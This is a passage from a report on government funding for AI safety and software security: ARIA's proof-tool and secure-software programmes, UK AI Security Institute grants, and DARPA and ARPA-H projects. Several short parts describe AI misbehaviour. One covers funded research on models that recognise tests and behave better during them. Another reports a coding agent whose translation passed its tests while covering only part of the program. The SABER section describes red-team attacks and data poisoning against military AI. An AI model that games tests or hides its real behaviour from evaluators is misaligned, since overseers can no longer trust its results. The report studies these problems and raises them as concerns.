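ARIA then dropped the planned second phase for physical applications such as grids. Existing teams could finish their first phase, and ARIA said it might extend a few that had done exceptionally well. The original plan had depended on the possibility that the most dangerous AI would not become openly available, and ARIA concluded that events had ruled this out. A guaranteed controller could still run a grid well, but it would not stop an attacker using a different AI model with no gatekeeper.

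Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. Her new thesis in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She therefore aims to make society harder to attack, whatever AI the attackers have. This brings the programme much closer to d/acc, because it now funds work to protect software and infrastructure from AI instead of work to restrain AI.

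But the programme also lost its best chance to test its original idea. ARIA had wanted an organisation to run a guaranteed AI system in practice, partly to answer sceptics who said nobody would use one. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices, but cybersecurity comes first and the programme ends in late 2027.

### Tools for proving software correct

ARIA moved the £18 million into an open-source toolkit that lets large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs together. The theory teams are developing a common language to describe systems that mix software, physical processes and chance. Other teams are building something like a database for proofs, which would accept only theorems that a checker had verified. Ammann compares the goal to the mathematical model of data that led to SQL, the language most business databases use.

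The toolkit is also meant to help people write and inspect specifications, which state what the software should do. As AI takes over the search for proofs, mistakes are most likely to survive in the specification, because the checker does not test whether the specification is right. The teams working on social questions study who should decide how much risk is acceptable, and how a regulator could rely on a company's proof about its own product.

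### Builders and attackers

In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for important software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. An American military research programme had already shown that software built this way, including software on a helicopter, could withstand skilled attackers, but the work was very slow. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) call for proposals, verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. ARIA wants to know whether AI can make such proofs practical for software that people already depend on.

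One of its suggested targets is SSH, the system administrators use to log in to remote servers. A single flaw in an SSH program can give an attacker control of millions of machines. A team might write a new version and prove that no input from a stranger can corrupt its memory or bypass the login. If the new version worked with existing SSH software, administrators could install it without rebuilding anything else.

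Blue teams, which build the software, work in eight-week cycles. They spend the first six weeks writing and verifying a component. An independent red team, which has watched the work throughout, then attacks the component for a week. In the last week, the blue team studies the results and agrees on a new target with ARIA. A typical blue team has two to four people and a budget of around £2.5–3.5 million, including up to about £200,000 per cycle for computing.

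The red team attacks software that comes with a proof because the specification may have a gap, as in the example of the file-unpacking library. A successful attack on a component with a valid proof could be the most useful result, because it would show other teams what to specify next time.

Even perfect proofs would not prevent most of the cost of cybercrime. ARIA's plan excludes phishing, badly configured systems and tampering with suppliers, and it estimates that the remaining attacks account for 30–40 percent of that cost. The call values stopping all of these remaining attacks at £1 trillion or more a year worldwide. The figure is a rough projection from an old estimate of total losses, and because it assumes a full solution, it is little help in valuing a handful of components.

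The terms do more to encourage adoption than those of most grants. Every team has to publish its specifications and proofs, although it may keep ownership of the software. If a team has taken no steps towards selling or deploying its system within 12 months of finishing, ARIA can give the commercial rights to someone else or require the team to make the code open source. Under a strict version of d/acc, the code would have to be open from the start, but a company may be more willing to support a product for years if it can sell it.

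ARIA planned to fund three to six blue teams and one red team. It has since backed eight projects with £22 million, an average of £2.75 million each. According to its programme overview, which doesn't name the recipients, the projects' targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA still accepts applications from blue teams and reviews them each quarter, though it may fund none in a given quarter.

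### What people can use so far

If the teams started on 1 September as planned, they have completed one cycle and are near the end of the building stage in their second. Probably none of them has yet replaced software that millions of people use, and ARIA's overview reports no finished component or red-team result.

At least seven of the 22 theory projects, which are among the older parts of the programme, had closed by September, according to ARIA's list of funded projects. Together, the projects are meant to produce a definition of the new languages about as long as a doctoral dissertation. This document could be a necessary foundation, but it is not a tool that hospitals or power companies can install.

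The most practical progress ARIA describes comes from a team working on medicine supply chains, led by the chief executive and chief technology officer of the start-up HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of how drugs move from factory to patient, and identified the most promising uses. It is now working with companies to test the results. This is a sensible way to find out what customers need, but the work is still some distance from regular use. ARIA does not report any organisation running a critical system backed by a proof from the programme, and the guaranteed grid controller remains a thought experiment.

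### Anthropic's proofs for 123 libraries

Outside ARIA, the search for proofs has become much faster. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal verification firm. Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code, the form that a processor runs, for 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs total 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library.

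The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Such testing can find crashes but can't prove that none are possible. Claude turned the tests into proofs that the test program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. In some cases it first had to repair the library, and some of the bugs it found had gone unnoticed for years.

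This result suggests Dalrymple's decision was sound. He had predicted that AI companies would develop much of what ARIA was about to buy, and eleven months later one of them had done so for proofs about software. The result also raises the awkward question of whether the rest of the programme funds work that would have happened anyway.

Claude's proofs cover test programs that do one thing at a time, built for RISC-V, a type of processor much less common in phones and servers than those based on Arm or Intel designs. Future work may remove those limits fairly quickly. The harder limit to remove is that Claude proved the same kind of property for every library. A memory error means much the same thing in a program that opens photographs as in one that reads fonts, so nobody had to define correct behaviour from scratch for each library.

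A login system needs more than that, because it can handle memory perfectly and still admit an employee who was dismissed yesterday. Another of ARIA's suggested targets is the software that decides which devices may connect to a private network. Its specification has to cover what happens when someone adds a device, replaces its key or withdraws its access, and require that unauthorised devices stay locked out at every step. Someone who knows how the network is used has to write the specification, because a faster search for proofs won't reveal that it omits a case such as a stolen laptop.

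A test that ARIA cites as evidence of AI's progress has the same gap, because the models started with finished specifications, which most real software doesn't have. In 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave ready-made AI models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in one programming language and 27 percent in another, though those rates are probably out of date. Leo de Moura, who created the proof checker Lean, discusses the growing importance of specifications with Lorica in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026).

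Companies are also starting to work on this. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code proves that compiled code behaves as intended, including in security libraries, according to TWiT.tv's *What Is Formal Code Verification and Why Does it Matter* (2026). Cryptography is a good place to start because published standards already define the right answer mathematically, whereas no such standards exist for who should have access to a particular hospital's network.

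ARIA would therefore add little by paying for better proof search, and it was right to stop. Its specifications and attack reports become more useful as proofs get easier to produce, because the specifications give AI models something worth proving and the reports show where earlier specifications failed. Anyone, including Anthropic, can use the specifications once they are public. Companies may eventually write good specifications themselves, but they have less reason to pay independent attackers to find the gaps and to publish the results.

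Dalrymple hoped that AI companies would train their models on the toolkit, because a proof checker gives feedback that is harder to cheat than ordinary software tests. But Anthropic and Theorem managed 180 million lines apparently without it, and a company whose models already work well with one set of tools needs a strong reason to adopt another. If no major AI developer or software company is using the toolkit by the end of 2027, most of the money moved into it will be hard to justify. Few other funders would have paid for the theory projects, so ARIA can fairly claim that the research would not have happened without its funding, but it may turn out that nobody needed the results.

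### Scaling Trust

ARIA's second programme in this area, Scaling Trust, has nearly £50 million to help AI agents deal securely with one another on people's behalf. An agent that books a delivery, for example, has to check whether the other agent really represents the company it claims to, and determine how much it can safely reveal. Competing companies have little reason to build shared protections, particularly ones that rivals could use for free.

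ARIA's page on the programme lists seven tooling projects in its first group. They include a centre for cryptographic infrastructure co-led from the University of Cambridge, a University of Edinburgh project on the security of systems with many agents, and an attempt to hide identifying patterns in the movements of robots. Two more teams work on theory, and their topics include AI models that learn to supply a checkable proof with each answer. According to *ARIA Scaling Trust*, theory research centres can receive £2–3 million each, and smaller projects £100,000–300,000.

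ARIA has also set aside about £10 million over three years for one partner to run the Arena, a competition that tests the resulting tools and agents with open-ended tasks and deliberate attacks, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. The tools are open source by default, which suits d/acc better than the ownership terms for Safeguarded AI's blue teams. ARIA will award further grants every quarter, some of them to address gaps that the first group exposes.

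## Grants from government AI safety and security institutes

The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, mainly tests advanced AI models, but it has also launched three grant funds since 2024. The largest by far pays for research on the models themselves. The institute spreads its grants across dozens of research teams, while ARIA concentrates its money on a few programmes, each shaped by one director.

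| Fund | Money announced | Size of each grant | Applications | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | £4 million, from a planned £8.5 million | Up to £200,000 | Over 300 | 20 |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million | £50,000–200,000 | No public figure | No public list |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | £50,000–1 million | Over 800 | 60 |

### Seed grants for places that use AI

The UK government's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) proposed research on the systems around AI models, because the harm a model can do depends partly on where people use it. A garbled sentence, for example, could do much more damage in a patient's list of allergies than in a holiday email. The plan was to award about 20 exploratory grants and then invite bids for larger projects. The first phase had £4 million, and later phases would bring the total to £8.5 million, according to Computer Weekly's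 *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*.

The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* describes how the grants were chosen. Two public research funders ran the assessment, and more than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82. An expert panel under Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, then compared the proposals, and the institute made the final choice. The £4 million awarded works out at about £27,000 per outside reviewer, whereas two people at Coefficient Giving can now approve a far larger grant. The institute's process was probably fairer to applicants, but it took a lot of reviewing for the amount awarded.

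Five of the 20 projects give an idea of the range.

| Field | Led from | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | Newton's Tree, a health technology company | Overseeing language models in clinical use |
| Finance | University of Edinburgh | An AI guide to investment strategies |
| Public order | Alan Turing Institute | AI-made disinformation during security incidents |
| Dangerous industries | The Health and Safety Executive's research centre and Emlyn Square | Safe use of AI at high-hazard sites |
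| Privacy | Southampton, University College London and Queensland University of Technology | AI models that work out where someone took a photo |

Only the public order and privacy projects clearly deal with people who use AI against others. Most of the 20 projects study what may go wrong when an organisation adopts AI. For example, supervising a hospital's language model makes the hospital safer from that model's mistakes, but not from a criminal who uses a different one. The finance project is harder to classify, because its title describes an investment aid and the institute doesn't explain how it would protect the financial system. None of the 20 titles mentions elections or electricity grids, although ministers had given energy as an example of a sector to protect.

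The 20 projects were due to run for about 12 months, so all of them should have finished by now. The institute does not appear to have published a list of their results, and there is no official count of how many produced a public paper or tool. Many probably published something, since universities led most of them. The institute has not reported any hospital, factory or police force using the results.

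### The Challenge Fund's missing winners

The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* announced a £5 million fund on 5 March 2025, with the successful projects to be named within 12 weeks, by 28 May. At the permitted grant sizes, £5 million would pay for between 25 and 100 projects. The fund kept taking applications until 1 August, according to its entry on the government's procurement site, Contracts Finder (2025). No list of winners appears to be public, so the £5 million can be counted only as a commitment.

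The application process was meant to be quick. Researchers at universities and non-profits anywhere in the world could send a short expression of interest. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, those who passed this stage spent about two weeks improving a full proposal with one of the institute's researchers, and the institute aimed to decide within another four weeks. Applicants also had to propose research that would not happen without the money. Few public funders make this an explicit condition, though every applicant has an obvious reason to claim they meet it.

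Business Wales' *Challenge Fund* lists the fund's four subjects as safeguards, which stop people from misusing a model, control, alignment and societal resilience. The first three are research on AI models. Only the fourth is directly about protecting the wider public, and without a list of awards, nobody outside the institute can tell how much of the £5 million went to societal resilience.

### The Alignment Project

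The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with £15 million from the institute and partners including Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and ARIA. In February 2026 it grew to £27 million. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the increase, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that it received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is about one in 13 of all applications and about three in five of those shortlisted.

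Each shortlisted applicant works for three or four weeks with a "research sponsor", an expert who helps to improve the plan and the budget. The sponsor does not sit on the panel that judges the proposal. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) gives the reason as avoiding "advocacy bias", which is a sensible concern because people who have spent weeks improving a plan will tend to like it. The panel assesses relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver, and a proposal has to pass on all five. Winners may receive computing credits and scientific advice as well as cash. Companies can also apply, but may have to give an investor shares in return.

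The funded projects cover a lot of ground:

- LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, both in ordinary language that people can read.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying what rules and incentives would keep AI systems in line, including what a system should remember or deliberately forget.
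- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers predict what sort of model they will get.
- Five researchers at the ELLIS Institute in Germany will spend two years on whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them.

The ELLIS work is directly relevant to the institute's own testing, because a test is poor evidence of how a model will behave after release if the model recognises the test and behaves better during it.

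AI companies are helping to pay for independent research on their own products through the Alignment Project, as they do through the AI Safety Fund. OpenAI says its money will not influence which projects win, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. That may be true, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows every funder to score applications by its own criteria. To check OpenAI's claim, an outsider would need to know who scored each project and who funded it.

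In February the AI Security Institute described the £27 million as the total available, but the institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes the same sum as awarded, which would make the average grant £450,000. Neither description separates cash from computing credits, and Amazon Web Services is one of the backers.

At its launch, the fund was large for its field. It had roughly $20 million, while Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* counted only about $12 million in technical alignment and oversight grants from Open Philanthropy in the previous year. Coefficient Giving, a private funder, has since granted $160 million to Resolution, more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. Resolution is led by Geoffrey Irving, who was the institute's chief scientist when the fund launched.

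### Why the three totals should not be added together

The Challenge Fund, the Alignment Project and the first phase of the systemic grants total £36 million, but this is not defence spending.

The Alignment Project accounts for three quarters of the grant money from these institutes. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets two questions for applicants: how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, and how to design systems that don't try. Both concern the AI's own behaviour, so they don't cover an attacker whose AI model does exactly what it is told. Funders can include this money in defensive spending only if they count alignment as defence.

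That leaves at most £9 million, which assumes that every Challenge Fund grant went to societal resilience. This is very unlikely because the fund covers three other subjects. The £4 million for systemic safety is more defensible, but still slightly too high because, judging by their titles, at least four of the 20 projects mainly study how AI agents behave or make decisions. The other £4.5 million once planned for systemic safety should not be counted until somebody receives it.

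ARIA and Schmidt Sciences both back the Alignment Project, so a total that includes their budgets and the project's full £27 million may count some of the money twice.

### Canada and Australia

The Canadian AI Safety Institute has backed the Alignment Project since its launch, and its Australian counterpart joined in February 2026. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that also backs the project, advertised the funding call to researchers. The official announcements don't include the amount either country contributed.

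Pooling money like this means a small institute doesn't need its own reviewers, and a researcher can reach several governments with one application. Alignment methods developed in one country can also be used in others. But the partners depend on one set of priorities and one British timetable. When the UK institute postpones a round, researchers everywhere lose that route to Canadian and Australian money.

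In February 2026 the AI Security Institute and the government said a second round would open that summer. The project's website now lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely", although the institute expects to run other academic grants.

### When the seed money runs out

A grant of £200,000 might pay two researchers for a year, after overheads, which can be enough for a prototype. Before a hospital can rely on a program that spots mistakes in AI-written letters, for example, somebody has to connect it to the patient records, show that it is safe, train the staff and fix it when it breaks. Each of those jobs could cost more than the research did.

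The Alignment Project offers larger grants, but here too a team can meet every condition without anyone else using its work, because a paper, simulation or prototype counts as a finished result. The grants don't cover equipment meant mainly for use after the project ends, and further funding is possible but "not guaranteed". ARIA sets tougher deployment terms for its software builders.

Another difficulty is that the Alignment Project and the Challenge Fund normally pay monthly in arrears, after the team has reported on its milestones. A university can easily cover salaries until the money arrives, but a two-person non-profit may need a loan or a host organisation with cash in the bank.

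Short deadlines make hiring hard too. The Alignment Project recommended four to six months for work that the institute funds directly, and six to 24 months for projects in general. At an information session in August 2025, applicants objected that this left them hardly any time to recruit. The institute replied that applicants could include recruitment in their schedules. The limit seems to have been loose, since the British science department is funding the ELLIS team for two years.

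The department that pays for these grants doesn't run hospitals, banks or telephone networks, so a finished tool would still need a buyer elsewhere. The project on dangerous industries has better prospects than most because its research centre belongs to Britain's workplace safety regulator, which could put the findings into its guidance without buying anything. The Alignment Project also takes a free worldwide licence to use whatever its grantees invent and to pass it on to others, so the government could spread a useful tool if some public body wanted it.

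Small grants are still a reasonable way to start when a funder doesn't know which ideas will work, because it can try 20 and then put much more money into the best two or three. That was the plan in 2024, but the promised call for larger systemic projects does not appear to have opened. By August 2025 the institute was encouraging unsuccessful applicants to the systemic grants and the Challenge Fund to try the Alignment Project, which would be a poor fit for a proposal to protect hospitals. Without a second stage, the government has paid to identify promising ideas but has not followed up on them.

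### The institute's own verdict

The institute does not appear to have published an evaluation of any of the three funds. The closest is *Our 2025 year in review*, in which the institute's director, Beaumont (2025), wrote that its funding programmes had attracted "thousands of proposals" and were fuelling progress across disciplines. The number of proposals measures demand for funding. The review came too early to judge the Alignment Project, which made its first awards two months later, but the systemic projects were well under way and Beaumont mentions no results from them.

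The same review gives much more detail about the work of the institute's own staff. They found dozens of weaknesses in the biological safeguards of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Governments, companies and academics also use their free testing software, Inspect, which counts as adoption in the sense used here. On this evidence, the institute has been better at building tools than at getting them from grantees, perhaps because its staff already work with the companies and governments that need them.

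In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million for the institute, Ingham (2026) reports in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) says the money is for testing, research and technical standards, but gives no separate sum for grants.

Other parts of the package are closer to direct protection. They include £65 million for tracking dangerous pathogens and developing medical countermeasures, and £100 million for a biosecurity laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered the laboratory up to £200 million between them in computing, access to models and technical help rather than cash. A new £25 million challenge fund for British AI and cybersecurity innovators is separate from the institute's own Challenge Fund and about six times the size of the systemic grants'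 first phase. A seed project with a working security tool might get follow-on funding there. Most of the 20 seed projects deal with other subjects, such as courts, workplaces and wearable devices, and would still have nowhere obvious to apply.

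## United States federal research on software security

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, tries to avoid the problems Britain's seed projects had by looking for a future user during the research. DARPA and its younger health counterpart, ARPA-H, pay companies and universities to secure software that the armed forces and hospitals already depend on. They buy this work under contract, so a team that falls behind can lose its funding.

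### How a programme runs

DARPA lets its managers define their programmes and set the direction of the research, much as ARIA does with its directors. Researchers apply only after a manager has turned an idea into a plan. Wallach, who manages the TRACTOR programme, gives its dates in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (2026). In December 2022 he proposed replacing the programming language C, and by March 2023 DARPA was asking when he could start. DARPA announced the programme in July 2024, took proposals until November, and started work in June 2025, two and a half years after Wallach proposed the idea. Coefficient Giving's quickest grants took far less time.

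A DARPA programme manager can discuss a future programme freely until the agency publishes the call for proposals. After that, the manager has to post answers where every applicant can read them, so researchers who already know the manager have a head start. Once DARPA has chosen its teams, which it calls performers, it has allocated the budget and newcomers usually can't join. DARPA also funds "seedlings", typically worth less than $1 million, for ideas that aren't ready for a full programme.

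The contracts set deliverables and deadlines, and Wallach warns that DARPA may cut low performers. One DARPA funding notice from 2025 allows the agency to fund only a first phase and make the second depend on results and available money. A team may therefore receive less than the value announced in a press release.

### Why memory-safe code removes a class of flaws

C dates from the 1970s and is still used in systems ranging from smartphones to space vehicles. When DARPA (2024) announced TRACTOR, it acknowledged that the American military has many long-lived systems and depends on languages like C more than most. C lets a program write to almost any part of its own memory, and Wallach attributes about 70 percent of the reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Windows and the Chrome browser to memory errors in C and the related language C++.

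One of his examples is a short program that checks a password. It sets aside eight bytes of memory for what the user types and keeps a number elsewhere in memory, initially zero, that records whether the password was right. C copies the user's text into the eight bytes without checking that it fits, so a long entry can overwrite the number and give access to someone who doesn't know the password.

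Rust, a newer language that runs about as fast, prevents this by storing each list's length with the list and stopping the program if it tries to write past the end. Rust's compiler, the tool that turns source code into instructions for a processor, also tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory. It rejects code that would use memory after releasing it, a mistake that in C can let an attacker put their own data where the program expects its own. Programmers who use Rust still make these mistakes, but the compiler rejects the program or the program crashes instead of letting an attacker break in.

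A crash can do a lot of damage. In November 2025, a Rust program crashed because a value it needed was missing, which led to an outage at the internet company Cloudflare. Rust also doesn't catch logic errors or stop attacks that exploit processor timing. Programmers can bypass some of its checks by marking code as "unsafe", which is sometimes necessary when Rust code has to work with C.

The main obstacle is the cost of rewriting old code. Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion for a billion lines, or $1,000 a line, which few owners of working software would pay.

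### TRACTOR: translating C into Rust

TRACTOR, short for Translating All C to Rust, aims to automatically produce translations as good as a skilled Rust developer's, according to DARPA's *TRACTOR* page. Mechanical translators already exist, but they keep C's coding patterns. *ORBIT* (Farrukh, Palit and colleagues, 2026) tested the best-known one, C2Rust, and found that on average 69.6 percent of the lines it produced were unsafe, which leaves the code with little of Rust's protection. Language models write much more natural Rust, but they may change what the program does or leave parts of it out.

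Six teams are working on the problem, with methods that range from mostly machine learning to mostly program analysis. The universities of Wisconsin–Madison, California at Berkeley, Edinburgh and Illinois share a $5 million award, according to *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025). On a second team, the software firm Galois works with Immunant, the University of Texas at Austin and the University of Pennsylvania, according to its *CRISP & CLEAR* page. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) presents Intel's approach, which includes large-scale testing of whether the old and new programs behave alike.

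If all six awards were about the size of Wisconsin's, the research would cost around $30 million, but this is only a guess. DARPA's 2026 budget request puts the translation work under a $360.5 million line that also covers quantum technology and safer anaesthesia in the field. HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities*, a summary of that line, gives no separate amount for TRACTOR.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which is not one of the teams being tested, writes the test programs and scores the translations. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) defines a pass as giving the same output as the C original on every test input. The laboratory publishes some of the programs six months before an evaluation and keeps others hidden so that teams can't tune their tools to the whole test. It also measures speed and readability, and counts the operations that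 need Rust's unsafe mode.

On the first set of programs, the six teams passed 82.2 percent on average, with a range of 48.0 to 98.7 percent, according to Farrukh and colleagues, who took the figures from the laboratory's evaluation. These programs were small and used only features of C that translate fairly naturally. The second set adds harder features, such as memory that one part of a program reserves and another part releases. It also comes with a modified version of libgit2, a library of about 100,000 lines for tracking changes to files. A good score on libgit2 would be much better evidence that a tool could handle software people depend on.

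Even a careful scoring system can miss unnecessary unsafe code, because an automatic count of unsafe operations doesn't show whether they were needed. Okhravi and colleagues describe a translation that contained safe and unsafe versions of the same function, but the program never called the safe one. Somebody has to read the code to find such cases.

A translator can also pass its own tests without translating the whole program. Farrukh and colleagues gave a coding agent a 1,212-line program with no further guidance, and the result compiled and passed its tests. But the agent had translated only 64 percent of the functions and 3 percent of the original tests. AI companies have since released much better models, so this probably happens less often now. Still, however good the model is, tests chosen by the translator are weak evidence that the translation succeeded.

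ORBIT, a system from the same researchers that puts more structure around the agent, passed 9 of 13 particularly hard TRACTOR programs. Several of its mistakes were tiny. For example, C stops writing out a piece of text at the first zero byte, while the Rust function that ORBIT used continues to the end. A reviewer could easily miss that difference, and another program that relied on the old behaviour would break.

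Program size is a further difficulty. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) note that earlier agents did reasonably well on standalone programs of hundreds to thousands of lines, but that nobody had shown them working on real interpreters, the large programs that run code written in other languages. They developed their own method, Reboot, to try to handle such programs.

Wallach argues that TRACTOR is still needed, even though language models are now so good at writing code, because translation was never the hardest part. Old software often lacks a thorough set of tests, and the code may be the only record of what it should do. TRACTOR has to give the people who maintain a program enough evidence to justify abandoning code that works. I largely agree, since providing that evidence becomes a larger share of the work as translation gets easier.

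Anthropic's proofs for 123 libraries suggest that developers could keep old code and prove properties of it instead of translating it into Rust. The maintainer wouldn't have to learn Rust. Translation has an advantage when the code later changes, because the Rust compiler checks every change automatically, whereas a change to the old code may require a new proof.

If not all code can be translated, Wallach would start with parsers, which read files and messages from outside the program. He says hand-written parsers are arguably the source of 80 percent of reported vulnerabilities in C and C++ software.

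### PROVERS: proofs for ordinary engineers

PROVERS (Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems) is a programme on formal verification, which ARIA also funds. It follows HACMS, the DARPA programme behind the helicopter software that ARIA cites. Formal verification took more expertise than most engineers have, according to ExecutiveGov, and PROVERS is meant to make it usable by non-experts.

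Much of the work in verification comes after the first proof. If an engineer adds a sensor to a drone and changes the format of one message, the proof may fail in a dozen places, most of them trivial, and an expert has to work out which failure matters. On its *PROVERS* page, DARPA promises tools that reduce this repair work and guide engineers towards designs that are easier to prove. In *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)*, Cofer (2024) describes the project at the aerospace company Collins, which aims to build the tools into the process that developers already use.

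BAE Systems has a $6 million contract from DARPA, according to the company's press release, *DARPA Awards FAST Labs $6m PROVERS Contract* (2024). A Carnegie Mellon University team that includes three computer scientists and a philosopher has a grant to help non-experts prove that their code is correct, according to the university's *Enabling Developers to Write Provably Correct Software*.

DARPA planned to pair toolmakers with teams that supply a real platform for testing the tools, which is a sensible way to find out whether working engineers can use them. However, DARPA's *Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2023) allows for a classified platform in the second phase, in which case outsiders might never learn how well the tools worked. TRACTOR's public tests are much more useful to a hospital or an open-source project deciding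 whether to trust the result.

### SABER: attacking the military's own AI

SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) tests AI systems rather than repairing ordinary software. Researchers have shown many ways to trick AI, but mostly in laboratories where they controlled the data and could inspect the model. DARPA says these results may not show how well an attack would work in a military operation.

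The programme therefore forms a red team from its contractors and has it attack ground vehicles and drones. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the ground vehicle has colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and the drone has colour and thermal cameras. The red team must consider several sensors together, because a painted pattern that fools a camera may not affect lidar. DARPA also varies how much the attackers know about the system.

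Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems are taking part (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). The vehicles they assess could enter service within one to three years, so the military could still act on the red team's findings.

SABER is a poor fit for d/acc because a drone that an enemy can't confuse is a better weapon as well as safer for the soldiers who rely on it. Including SABER in a total for defensive AI means counting protection of the military's AI as protection of the public.

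### UPGRADE: repairing hospital devices

ARPA-H's UPGRADE programme is a cybersecurity initiative for hospitals, which have many connected devices and few people to look after them, and can't easily switch off a ventilator to install an update. Potomac Officers Club's *ARPA-H Launches $50M Cybersecurity Initiative for Health Care Facilities* gives the budget as $50 million.

ARPA-H divided the work into four parts that would fit together roughly as follows. One tool looks for a flaw in a device such as an infusion pump, and another writes a defence against it. The hospital tests the defence on a digital twin, a detailed software model of the pump, instead of on a pump connected to a patient. A shared platform then helps staff decide which devices to update and when.

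A Vanderbilt University team will receive up to $7 million, a seventh of the programme's budget, for a system called ARMOR-H (Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt researchers receive funding for ARPA-H UPGRADE project to protect medical devices* (2026)). The university announced the award in February 2026, so the project is at an early stage. An earlier group of six ARPA-H awards, called DIGIHEALS, also included automated patching of medical devices.

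Getting repairs adopted may be harder than the technical work. A hospital usually can't rewrite a pump's software by itself, and SecurityWeek reports that ARPA-H expects to need the cooperation of device makers, hospital staff and security experts. A manufacturer responsible for the pump's safety may be slow to accept a repair written by someone else's AI.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help, ended in August 2025, and the finalists released their systems as open-source software. Anyone who runs or adapts them has to keep them working with new AI models and check the repairs they suggest. In the final, the systems found six previously unknown flaws in real C software but patched none of them, according to CyberScoop. TRACTOR might help to fill that gap.

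### What the budgets show

The Pentagon's research budget is growing very quickly, but the part that funds TRACTOR is not. The figures below are from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the official list of military research spending.

| Pentagon budget | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research, development and testing | $143.3 billion | $210.4 billion | $343.7 billion |
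| Applied research | $6.2 billion | $7.9 billion | $6.1 billion |
| Basic research | $2.7 billion | $2.4 billion | $2.1 billion |

Compared with 2025, the 2027 request would multiply the total by 2.4 and cut basic research by a fifth. Most of the growth would be in prototypes and in systems already in use. The 2026 total includes $65.5 billion from a law separate from the regular annual budget.

The University of Washington's *More Information on the Administration Budget Request* (2026) shows that the proposed cuts to basic research, the category that covers DARPA's translation work, would fall on the Army, Navy and Air Force. Basic research in the defence-wide account, which includes DARPA, would rise by $13.7 million to $800.1 million, while defence-wide applied research would lose $319 million. The overall cut of a fifth therefore can't be assumed to apply to TRACTOR. DARPA also moved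 its translation work into a new budget line in its 2026 request, so a fall in the line that previously funded it doesn't show that the work was cut.

ARPA-H's *Congressional Justification for Appropriations Committees* (2026) requests $945 million for 2027. UPGRADE's entire budget is about 5 percent of that. The National Science Foundation, which mainly funds universities, supports open-source security through its Safe-OSE programme. The administration wants less than $4 billion for the whole foundation in 2027.

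These are requests, and Congress often disagrees. It rejected or softened most of the research cuts the administration proposed for 2026, according to Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026).

The greater threat may be to the agencies that would help people use the results. The White House tried to cut about $490 million from the $3 billion 2026 budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian agency for cyber defence. Resistance in Congress reduced the proposed cuts to between $130 million and $300 million. Government Executive (2026) reports that the 2027 proposal would cut over $200 million more than the White House's earlier request. CISA is the agency best placed to recommend DARPA's tools to water companies, but it might no longer have the staff to do so when the tools are finished.

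### From demonstration to service

RACER, the DARPA programme that developed SABER's ground vehicle, has come closest to completing the handover. Its software drives vehicles across rough country and can adapt to new terrain in about a day, where earlier systems often took weeks. After eight experiments, DARPA has given the technology to the Army and the Marine Corps, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA's RACER Program Crosses Finish Line*. DARPA is still working to get RACER into the military's regular purchasing programmes. At least two companies that grew out of the research, Field AI and Overland AI, can continue developing the technology.

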